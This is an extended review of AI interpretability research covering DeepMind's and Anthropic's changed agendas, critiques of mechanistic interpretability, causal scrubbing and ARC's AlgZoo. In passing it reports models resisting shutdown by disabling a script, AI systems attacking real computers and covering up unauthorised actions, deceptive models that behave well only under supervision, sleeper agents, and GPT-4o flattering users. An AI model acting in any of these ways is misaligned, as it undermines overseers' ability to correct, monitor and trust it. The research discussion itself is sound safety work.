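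The explanation does not cover every model either. Nanda and colleagues report that in follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's programming-focused Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. The DeepMind team could not investigate properly because the models are closed to outsiders. The team speculates that a model trained heavily on programming may tend to pursue anything that looks like a coding puzzle, such as disabling a script.

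From this and similar cases, the team concluded that looking inside a model is not inherently more rigorous than studying it from outside. Either kind of evidence can mislead, and rigour comes from trying to disprove explanations and from combining several sources. That is persuasive for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote about the conflict between its two instructions. If the model had weighed them without writing about them, researchers using the same approach would have had much less evidence.

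### Anthropic's new priorities

This was one of the main worries behind a similar change at Anthropic a year later. Its interpretability team had planned to reach full understanding by splitting networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The new horizon is 6 to 18 months, much shorter than the ten years in DeepMind's post. The team has also taken up research that describes a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction, whereas the old agenda worked up from components.

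Lindsey's main reason is that safety work needs interpretability now, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, people who read only a model's output will miss more of what goes wrong, and monitors that read activations will be needed more urgently.

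Another part comes from incidents that have already happened. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone then has to find the cause and explain it to the public. Lindsey's team has put considerable effort into such investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing that involved the UK's AI Security Institute. The investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation influenced it. DeepMind's team asked the same questions about the shutdown script, but here real systems had been attacked.

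Lindsey also wants interpretability to help Anthropic anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Before training a model, developers would like to know how it will apply what it learns from one set of examples to situations the examples don't cover.

The resulting programme includes monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into writing, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and basic science on how models think and generalise. A Chinese commentary on the update, 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), adds detail but mixes its own views with Anthropic's. According to the commentary, Anthropic considers present methods of monitoring activations too unreliable to be a main defence, but already useful for catching problems that other monitoring misses. To trace causes, researchers change the context, run the model again from the same point, examine its activations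 and look for the components responsible. AI research agents have made some early progress in finding such components. 新浪网 treats the basic science as long-term work that the team means to keep, and attributes the change partly to the difficulty of fully reverse engineering a large network.

Two months earlier, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a project in *Circuits Updates* that illustrates the tools involved. If someone asks a model for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, the model may work out "Peru" without writing it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a method for reading such concepts from a model's intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the result to turn a layer's activations into a list of words.

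Some positions give very noisy tables, which spoil the average. The improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. In results the researchers call preliminary, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. A tool like this could help a monitor notice a reasoning step that the model never wrote down, but it would not explain how the model arrived at that step or how it used it afterwards.

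Anthropic's change, like DeepMind's, emphasizes present models and practical results, but the argument for it is different. DeepMind's team found that it could often learn what it needed without looking inside the model. Lindsey expects methods that don't look inside the model to get worse, which would be a reason to study internals even if those methods still worked well today.

### Exploring first, testing later

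Lindsey had been doing this kind of practical work for some time, though more loosely than the DeepMind team recommends. With his help, Nanda and colleagues describe in their 2025 post how his group of five worked. The group took an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tried everything from features and probes to steering and prefilled answers until it understood what was going on. This often led to a practical task at the end. Lindsey thought such tasks were useful for checking a finding but not much help in reaching it, and he was wary of focusing on them too much.

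One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays with users. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before noticing that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to measure how strongly the model was playing that character. This gave them their first practical idea to test, that holding the model at the high end of this direction would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Nanda and colleagues accept that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task at the start.

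The DeepMind team attributes this success partly to good judgement and partly to access. Lindsey's group was among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, so it could find something new almost anywhere it looked. Most researchers lack that advantage, and Nanda and colleagues advise them to set a limit on open-ended exploration. Anthropic's new programme still has some room for the older style, since one of its three directions is basic science on model cognition.

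### The cost of looking inside

Studying a model's internals takes more effort than studying its outputs. Researchers have to obtain the activations, build tools to read them and check that the tools are not misleading. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, argues that pragmatic researchers do this extra work and then compete against people who do not. The post imagines two scoreboards, one for whether researchers have learned something real about how a model works and one for whether they have improved a chosen measure, such as how often a model deceives. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to keep both, but yogesh thinks the second soon becomes the priority because a better number is easy to show to others. In this view, the projects that survive are the ones that beat methods requiring less effort, whether or not anyone learned something from them.

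Suppose one team spends months studying how a model represents deception and builds a detector that catches 88 of every 100 lies. Another team asks a second language model to read the transcripts and catches 90. Judged by practical results, the first team did worse, and its line of research may end there, even if it has discovered something important about deception.

The post gives natural language autoencoders as its example of work that fails by both standards. These are Anthropic's paired language models for turning activations into text and back. A reader can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text. Worse, the model that writes the text may add plausible thoughts that the activation doesn't contain. For example, it could write that a model suspected it was being tested when the model had no such suspicion.

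The danger is real, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge it. Their training rewards the pair for reconstructing activations accurately, but does not directly reward faithful or even readable text. Still, "fails on both scoreboards" goes too far, because the explanations became more informative during training in all three models tested. The automated investigators that did better with this tool could also succeed without seeing the data that had made their model misaligned. That matters because Nanda and colleagues had objected that investigators in the earlier hidden-goal experiment could search the training data. The tool seems useful for producing suspicions, provided that someone checks them by other means, as the Anthropic researchers did.

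DeepMind's post partly answers this criticism, though it appeared months earlier. It distinguishes research that offers a better method from research that offers an insight. A new method has to beat alternatives that take less effort. If the research instead offers an insight that matters for safety, researchers need only derive a prediction from it that could easily have failed and show that the prediction holds.

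A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin illustrates the difference. They wanted to know what a model gains when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a model before and after such training and saw that the two versions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the trained model went back to correct itself. The untrained model could also correct itself reasonably well if someone supplied the "Wait". The researchers guessed that it already had the skill but had not learned when to use it. To test this, they had the untrained model write the text and used the trained one only to decide when it should go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. Nobody would use it in a product, since the trained model does better alone, but its performance tested the researchers' understanding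 of what the training had changed.

This answers the claim that measuring results must displace understanding. The answer applies less to researchers who build tools, and Nanda and colleagues believe that most safety-relevant contributions are tools, because particular facts about today's models may not hold for later ones. Most pragmatic projects must therefore still be compared with methods that take less effort, and projects that study model internals will often do worse.

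An interpretability tool that loses to another method may still be useful alongside it. The DeepMind team counts it as an advantage of interpretability that its evidence can be wrong in different ways from other evidence. If the two lie detectors above made their mistakes independently, the transcript reader would miss 10 lies in 100 and the detector that reads activations would catch 88% of those, leaving about one missed. Real detectors would probably miss some of the same lies, and using both would produce more false alarms. But the useful comparison is between the transcript reader alone and the two together, and the second detector will add more if models continue to put less of their reasoning into words.

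## The case against the mechanistic approach

Researchers can train a probe to recognise deception from a model's activations without knowing how the model deceives, and some critics think the field should have worked this way from the start. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued for this in an AI Frontiers article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a month after Amodei's essay appeared. By "mechanistic" they mean work that begins with neurons and circuits and builds up to an account of behaviour. They don't object to researchers looking inside models, but they think neurons and circuits are the wrong place to start.

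### The argument from complexity

Scientists who study very complex systems rarely begin with the smallest parts. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. In such systems, huge numbers of weak connections produce behaviour that no single part shows. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are systems of this kind, and that complexity is part of what makes them powerful. They also point out that people can't fully explain their own choices. A driver who picks one of two adjacent parking spaces often cannot say why, because too many small influences affected the decision. Similarly, a model's reasoning may not break down into steps a person could follow.

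Critics also point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller one. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often arise in those cases.

The point about paragraphs hardly weakens Gao's programme. Thousands of separate explanations, one for each feature, could pass his tests, and programmers already maintain systems with millions of lines of code that none of them could hold in mind. The point about rare cases is harder to answer. If a model misbehaves only in unusual circumstances, an account of what it usually does can score well on average and still miss the problem.

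### Five disappointments

Hendrycks and Hiscott say researchers have already tried the approach for a long time, and they review five lines of work. Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Some neurons seemed to respond to whiskers, but neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and many of the images are too strange to interpret. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision. In 2020 researchers set layers of a model to random values and found that the maps barely changed, which suggests that the maps did not show what the model had learned.

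In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components involved in one task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind was also disappointed with sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from the mechanistic approach "roughly nonexistent". They would let some exploration continue with fewer resources, but advise anyone making plans to assume that the approach will fail.

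The list mixes different kinds of failure. A saliency map scores parts of the input and doesn't describe a mechanism, so its failure is little evidence about circuits. The BERT result shows the risk of relying on one dataset, which applies to anyone who interprets activations at any level. The Chinchilla study is closest to what the critics are attacking. It took a lot of work to produce a partial explanation.

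### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott would start from representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out this approach, which draws on cognitive neuroscience, and applied it to problems such as honesty and power-seeking. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, so he is recommending a method he helped develop. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading a representation and then using it to control the model.

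To find how a model represents honesty, for example, researchers run it on many pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask for a truthful answer. They look for the pattern of activations that separates the two groups and check it on new prompts. They can then use the pattern as a steering vector. None of these steps requires knowing what any single neuron does.

Someone tracing a circuit wants to know how the model gets from one step to the next. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, gives an arithmetic example in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated comic song about rival methods. A model correctly completes "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16, and researchers suspect that one group of activations stores the sum in brackets. They run the model on "3 * (2 + 1) =", copy those activations into the first problem, and let it finish. If they are right, the model now answers 6,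 because it is multiplying 2 by 3. An honesty direction, by contrast, may separate honest answers from dishonest ones very well without showing the steps that led the model to either.

Hendrycks and Hiscott report that uses of the top-down method they favor include making models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. They also argue that the "MRI for AI" Amodei wants should be a top-down tool, because an MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are associated with certain tasks but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron.

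Some of their objections apply to their own proposal. A direction reduces a concept to one list of numbers, which compresses it more heavily than most circuit diagrams do and could lose rare cases just as easily. They also criticize sparse autoencoders for doing worse than a simple baseline. But Potts reports that on AxBench, a benchmark Potts helped create, no method that works through a model's representations beat prompting at the basic version of steering.

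### The earlier attack

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long reply to Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risks from AI. Segerie's broadest objection was that whatever people hoped to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. For example, Segerie argued that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have done so through ordinary prompting.

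Segerie also argues, following the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, that a deceptive model may contain no deceptive plan to find, just as a factory robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. The model might behave well under supervision because that is generally a good way to gain influence, and start planning a betrayal only when it sees an opportunity. This is a serious problem for any tool that looks for deceptive thoughts, including top-down tools. It is less of a problem for complete understanding, since a full account of the weights would have to include whatever makes the model take the opportunity.

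Segerie also criticised the hope of making a model safe by listing its features. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises dangerous guns, and Segerie compared judging features one by one to judging a molecule by its atoms. Elhage and colleagues partly answered this objection by asking which circuits the deception features take part in. Segerie thought that moving from features to circuits changed nothing important. This conclusion seems hasty, because the connections between features would distinguish recognising a gun from deciding to use one.

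Segerie later reviewed the post's claims and made several concessions, mostly in favour of the top-down methods. Segerie judged that the claim that auditing for deception was "out of reach" had become a little too strong, and admitted having been overconfident in dismissing control through a model's representations as another form of prompting or fine-tuning. Segerie was also very surprised by how well simple probes caught "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. But Segerie kept the broadest complaint, and still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat classical methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

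### Must reverse engineering be nearly complete?

In a comment on Segerie's post, Ryan Greenblatt narrowed the criticism to work that builds up from neurons and circuits. Greenblatt wrote that such work "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful", whereas top-down methods could be useful with much less success.

Greenblatt also described what very ambitious success would look like. Researchers would divide a model into parts and be able to understand almost any part picked at random. They would understand the model well enough to build an AI that works as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, the written explanation would be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, and people would query it instead of reading it through.

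In December 2023, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues debated how much of a model's performance an explanation should recover in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* The argument for a very high standard starts from how explanations are usually scored, with a crude baseline at 0% and the full model at 100%. On this scale, the smallest version of GPT-2 is already most of the way to GPT-4. By a rough estimate in the dialogue, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance reduces it to the level of GPT-3.5.

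Suppose the baseline's average error is 7.0 and a new model's is 2.0. An explanation that recovers 98% of the difference leaves an error of 2.1. If the previous model's error was also 2.1, the explanation may have left out everything the new model can do that the old one could not, and safety researchers worry most about these new abilities. An explanation that recovers 90% could mostly cover grammar and common facts.

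If Greenblatt is right, partial reverse engineering would do little for safety except as a step towards complete reverse engineering. Researchers who did not expect to finish would do better to use top-down methods, such as probes and steering vectors, or to study outputs. Those who kept working on circuits would need goals about as ambitious as Gao's.

Nanda found the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compelling but doubted the conclusion. In Nanda's view, most of GPT-4's advantage comes from a few crucial places where it gets something right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than from being slightly better everywhere. Researchers might then explain those places and leave the rest alone. The sceptics replied that it would be very hard to explain the important components without understanding the others.

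Oliver Habryka, another participant, suggested asking a model an innocent question and watching whether neurons associated with murder and deception became active. One reply was that a probe would do this more effectively. So the claim that partial reverse engineering is useless is largely that an easier method could usually have revealed whatever truths it may uncover. This will not always hold. Goel and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's lost accuracy to features that kept attention heads from attending to the right option, and a probe for harmful intent could not have revealed this.

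In a comment on the dialogue, John Wentworth argued that researchers can make progress without a full explanation. If they show that a few variables almost completely determine an outcome, they have ruled out everything else as a direct influence, even if they can't yet say how those variables work. Wentworth accepted that such findings need a precision of around 99%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the field was already looking for them, but that 99% was hard to reach even for single behaviours and, as of 2023, nobody had done it.

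### Order among the parts

The comparisons with other sciences prove less than Hendrycks and Hiscott intend. Biologists study genes, enzymes and cells, which are parts with identifiable functions inside very complex systems, even though they don't start from subatomic particles. Scientists have to choose a good level of analysis, and the comparison doesn't show that this level is above circuits. Potts replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and adds that "the biologists seem undaunted". This reply is only half convincing, because people designed the training procedure but not the weights, and a deterministic system can still be too complicated to follow.

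Experiments on networks are better evidence. According to Potts, swaps like the one in the arithmetic example often reveal "extensive, robust modular structure", but they can also mislead, because a powerful enough method will find apparent structure even in a network with random weights. Potts's main safeguard is to test the finding on new cases, where structure found in random networks fails to hold up.

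Nanda took induction heads as a sign that models are not simply a mess, since they recur across models. The sceptics in the dialogue questioned how much this explains, estimating that code which does only strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of what those heads contribute. Nanda's best example was a head in the smallest GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. A loose explanation recovered 77% of its effect and a more specific one 30–40%. The heads in both examples have real regularities, but a large part of what they do remains unexplained.

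Participants in a forum thread, *SAE vs. RepE*, disagreed over a similar case. Anthropic's researchers had traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then replaced the Texas features with features for China. One participant took this as a sign that the features were on the right track. Another pointed out that the researchers had multiplied the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. If the features had been cleanly separate, multiplying the Texas features by zero should have been enough.

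A tool may also find regularities that the model doesn't use. Lucius Bushnaq, in another comment on the dialogue, imagines a model that draws animals by setting fifty quantities, such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder might find a "giraffe" feature in it, although the part that does the drawing has no concept of a giraffe. A top-down contrast between prompts for giraffes and elephants would have the same problem. The resulting direction might steer the drawings well without showing that the model could also draw a unicorn.

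The complexity argument is stronger when it concerns how parts combine. The sceptics in the dialogue doubted that researchers could rule out scheming even if they had a complete program and understood every variable, because the parts might interact in ways nobody had foreseen. To address this doubt, researchers would need the higher-level organisation that Olah hoped to find, as well as regularities among the parts.

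### What a poor record can show

A run of disappointing methods makes success less likely but not impossible. Abram Demski told Segerie that much of the post amounted to saying that existing work is unimpressive, and added, "We can just do better work." Potts complains that people abandoned sparse autoencoders as abruptly as they had adopted them. Potts compares this to learning that jigsaws are only good for cutting curves and concluding that "carpentry is useless". Potts also says that Nanda's team gave complete reverse engineering about four years, when it might take 40 or even 400.

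Potts also lists fields that people once thought irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption and neural networks themselves. The list omits the fields that people dismissed and then rightly forgot. Richard Ngo made a better version of this argument in reply to Segerie. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, so a new science should not have to name its benefits in advance. Segerie objected that this proves too much. The argument would support almost any basic research, so it doesn't help a safety researcher choose which kind to do.

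Safety is also where Potts concedes most. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, Potts would put most of the near-term effort into large teams trying to make it misbehave. Potts would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because those tests will eventually start to fail.

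### Where the pragmatists stand

DeepMind's pragmatic team accepts much of this criticism. Like Segerie, it tries prompting and reading a model's output first, and those methods were enough for its shutdown study. The steering vector that Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembles standard representation engineering. Shah anticipated part of the pragmatic approach in a 2023 reply to Segerie. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt, said his own work covered a wider category than reverse engineering, and favoured practical tasks because a task "keeps you honest".

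Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, the pragmatists do not choose a level of analysis beforehand, and they remain open to sparse autoencoders and circuits where these help. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda called it "an enormous advantage" that researchers can see every parameter and activation.

That advantage matters more now than when Segerie wrote. Segerie preferred instead to keep models reasoning in plain English, where people could monitor them, and put the chance that models would reason this way at about 60%. The recent reports on Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra make that look less likely. They strengthen the case for reading activations, though probes and directions may do that just as well as circuits.

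## What complete understanding would mean

Gao wants to fully understand neural networks but has no rigorous definition of what that involves. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what the goal was, then suggested three possible versions, each easier than the last.

In the hardest version of complete understanding, a particular person can answer any question about the model without passing it to another system. The commenter thinks nobody could do this, because models pick up more of the world's detail than one person can hold. To explain everything a model does when it discusses beetles or Portuguese tax law, for example, a person would have to know at least as much about those subjects as the model does.

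An easier version lets the person take one question at a time and spend as long as necessary looking up the relevant parts of the model. Greenblatt's 200,000 pages of explanation, which people would query rather than read through, fit this description. The commenter still considers this version unattainable, because a perfect answer about one part of a model depends on what the other parts do. Suppose someone asks whether a model ever gives false information about medicines, and finds nothing wrong with the parts that deal with medicines. Another part, perhaps one that normally tracks dates, could still change the answers after a certain day, so the person has to check the rest of the model as well.

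That objection is strong for questions about whether a model will ever do something, but weaker for questions about a single run, such as why a model refused a particular request. For a single run, a researcher has one fixed set of activations and can change any of them to see whether the refusal depends on it.

In the easiest version, the person would argue for an answer without proving it, but the argument would still be far more robust than anything pragmatic methods could offer. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but real networks make it hard. One obstacle is self-repair, the compensation for disabled parts that also troubled the DeepMind team. Another is negative heads, which are attention heads that suppress the answer that other heads promote. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes self-repair as imperfect and noisy, and finds it across the whole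 range of training text, even when researchers disable only a single head. Part of it comes from a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components have written, and the exact neurons vary between prompts. So a researcher who disables a head and sees little change can't conclude that the head was unimportant.

The commenter asks why anyone who has weakened the goal this much would still call it ambitious rather than pragmatic. The label still fits if the argument has to cover everything the model might do. An argument that a model would lie on fewer than one input in a billion covers all inputs, including those nobody has tried, even though it is not a proof. A probe that catches 99% of the lies in a benchmark supports no such claim. The commenter still likes most of the ambitious projects and expects many of them to carry over better to future systems, but mainly objects to defending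 them by saying how good it would be to have something that is probably impossible.

A mathematician who read the same post raised the further possibility that researchers might find a good explanation for each small region of the data but never one that holds for all of it. They could then explain how a model handles English prose and how it handles computer code, but not how it handles a document that mixes them. A test of full understanding therefore has to specify which inputs the explanation should cover.

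### Swapping whatever should not matter

Causal scrubbing, Gao's preferred test of circuits, specifies the inputs from the start. The method comes from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whose *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) defines an explanation as a diagram of intermediate steps and a list of which part of the network carries out each step on a given dataset.

In a small example, each input contains three numbers. According to the explanation, part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of them is. The third number and part C are supposed to be irrelevant.

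This explanation permits many swaps. Part A should register "yes" on both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so researchers can swap its activations between the two inputs. They can also swap D's activations, since both inputs contain a number greater than 3 in one of the first two places. They can replace C's activation with one from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every kind of permitted swap at once, choosing the replacements at random. By the end, the network is running on activations from different inputs that agree only on what the explanation treats as important. In Redwood's largest case, these activations came from up to 51 inputs.

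Researchers can test whether a part is irrelevant by replacing its activations with those from another real input. The replacements have the usual range and variety and lack only a connection with the current input. Setting the activations to zero or to their average would be simpler, but those values may never occur in normal use, and the network could break for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

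Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The researchers believed the answer came from three attention heads, two that checked whether the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of each kind, and a third that checked whether any closing bracket came too early. The explanation recovered 88% of the network's performance when they also specified how the first two heads got their information, 84% when they specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when they specified it for all three. Each extra detail permits more swaps, so a more specific explanation has more chances to fail.

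The standard account of how induction heads work did worse at first, recovering only 35% of performance in a small language model. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding several other pathways.

These percentages are hard to interpret. For the bracket network, 100% means its normal average error of 0.0003, and 0% means its error when researchers shuffle the correct answers. The network is extremely confident, so shuffling produces a huge error and almost any sensible explanation scores far above zero. The explanation that scored 72% had an average error of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced, without looking at the brackets, would have produced an error of 0.57. "72% recovered" therefore makes the explanation sound much better than it was. It still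 captured something real, and its error was high because each mistake by such a confident network adds a lot to the average.

Wrong explanations can also pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the method can't show which one the network detects. An explanation that leaves out a negative head may score too well, because that head was lowering performance. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on artificial diagrams whose true workings were known. The method accepted correct explanations, but also some false ones when the swaps improved the output on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average unchanged. A low score is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than a high score is for it.

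Buck Shlegeris, who helped create causal scrubbing, later called its score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour researchers have explained. He also thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and doubted anyone would. The low scores helped persuade his team to abandon interpretability within months, and he wrote, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations." He advised researchers who study model internals to judge their methods by performance on practical tasks, and Nanda and colleagues later gave similar advice. Gao drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similarly poor scores.

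### Explaining a network by predicting its accuracy

The Redwood researchers were already interested in explanations that a computer could use without any person understanding them when they introduced causal scrubbing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the mathematical theory of keeping advanced AI safe, has taken this idea furthest. In January 2026, it offered a definition of explanation in response to the dispute between the ambitious and pragmatic programmes.

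According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, explaining a trained model means making a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. The estimate must be derived from the model's weights and structure, not generalised from sample inputs. For a model that picks one of ten positions, a guess of 10% accuracy made before looking at the weights already counts as a mechanistic estimate, though a very poor one. A good estimate would reach the true accuracy by working out what the weights do.

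ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The more practical one compares their error with the computation they require. Sampling is the baseline, because anyone can estimate a model's accuracy by running it on random inputs and counting the right answers. If a model is right 95.3% of the time, a sample of 1,000 inputs will usually give an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth. A mechanistic method matches sampling if it does as well with the same amount of computation.

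The stricter measure is surprise accounting, which counts surprise in bits. An event with a one-in-two chance carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event with a one-in-1,024 chance carries 10. ARC adds up the surprise in every fact the explanation relies on, then adds any surprise that remains in the model's accuracy given the explanation. It compares this total with the amount of selection in training. If only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would have worked as well, training supplied about 40 bits. Researchers fully understand the model when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection, because they can then explain its success without assuming more luck than training supplied.

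### Ten parameters and forty bits

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. In the family that ARC has studied longest, the network reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest. It reads them one at a time and keeps a short list of activations, h, as its memory. With xₜ for the number at position t, counting from 0, the equations are:

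h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(V hₜ + U xₜ)

scores = W hₙ

U holds the weights from the input to the memory, V the weights from the old memory to the new, and W the weights from the memory to the final scores, called logits. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest version has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand:

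U = (1, −1)

V = (−1, 1) in the first row and (1, −1) in the second

W = (1, −1) in the first row and (−1, 1) in the second

When the input is 3 and then 1, the network first multiplies U by 3 to get (3, −3), and the ReLU changes this to (3, 0). In the next step, V turns (3, 0) into (−3, 3). Adding U times 1, which is (1, −1), gives (−2, 2), and the ReLU changes this to (0, 2). Finally, W turns (0, 2) into scores of (−2, 2). The second score is higher, so the network correctly identifies the second number as the smaller one.

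A little algebra shows that this always works, without testing any inputs. Whether the first number is positive or negative, the scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

The trained version has the same layout and ten parameters, with two in U, four in V and four in W. It gets about one in 13,000 pairs wrong. To explain its accuracy, ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights became 1 and −1, which didn't change the network's behaviour. The remaining weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built version but different sizes.

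Each pair of numbers can be treated as a point on a plane. The network's second score minus its first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. The plane splits into six wedges that meet at the centre, and a₀ and a₁ are constant within each. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line where the two numbers are equal. In each of those four, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network always answers correctly.

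The other two wedges contain the line, so the network must correctly classify inputs very close to it. It can do so only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal, and in the trained network they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. Because they are not exactly equal, the network's dividing line is slightly tilted, which leaves a thin sliver of wrong answers in each wedge. Together the slivers cover about 1 part in 13,000 of the circle, very close to the measured error rate. This estimate took a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

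The surprise comes from the facts that had to be true of these particular weights:

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in V is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in 4 wedges | 4 bits |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to within 1 part in 2,048 in 2 wedges | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

Each yes-or-no check counts as 1 bit. Agreement to within 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, since 2,048 is 2¹¹. This agreement has to hold in two wedges. The rescaling and the algebra add nothing, because they do not depend on the particular weights. The accuracy itself leaves almost no surprise, since the calculation is nearly exact.

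ARC concludes that 40 bits plausibly matches the selection done by training, which probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal for the network to do well. This is the least certain step because nobody counted how many bits training supplied, so calling even a network this small "fully understood" rests partly on judgement. The only firm figure is an upper limit, the total size of the weights, which would be 320 bits for ten 32-bit weights.

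### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately is already too wasteful, because the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper, and each one adds to the surprise. ARC's researchers instead looked for approximate symmetries, so that one check could cover several regions. This gave them two estimates of the accuracy, one requiring more computation than the other. Both estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

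They have not managed this with a network of 16 neurons that reads ten numbers. It has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. They do understand some of it. Two of its neurons, numbers 2 and 4, work almost independently of the rest and keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum. On the numbers 2, 5 and 3 they behave roughly like this:

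| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is always the largest number so far (or zero, if no number has been positive). Three more neurons use these two. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do something similar, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and hand-built a network that is right 99% of the time.

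But that network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained one must work at least partly in some other way. The researchers understand five of the trained neurons, but their descriptions of these are only approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in their own design. As a result, they could not use what they knew to make a good estimate of the 95.3%.

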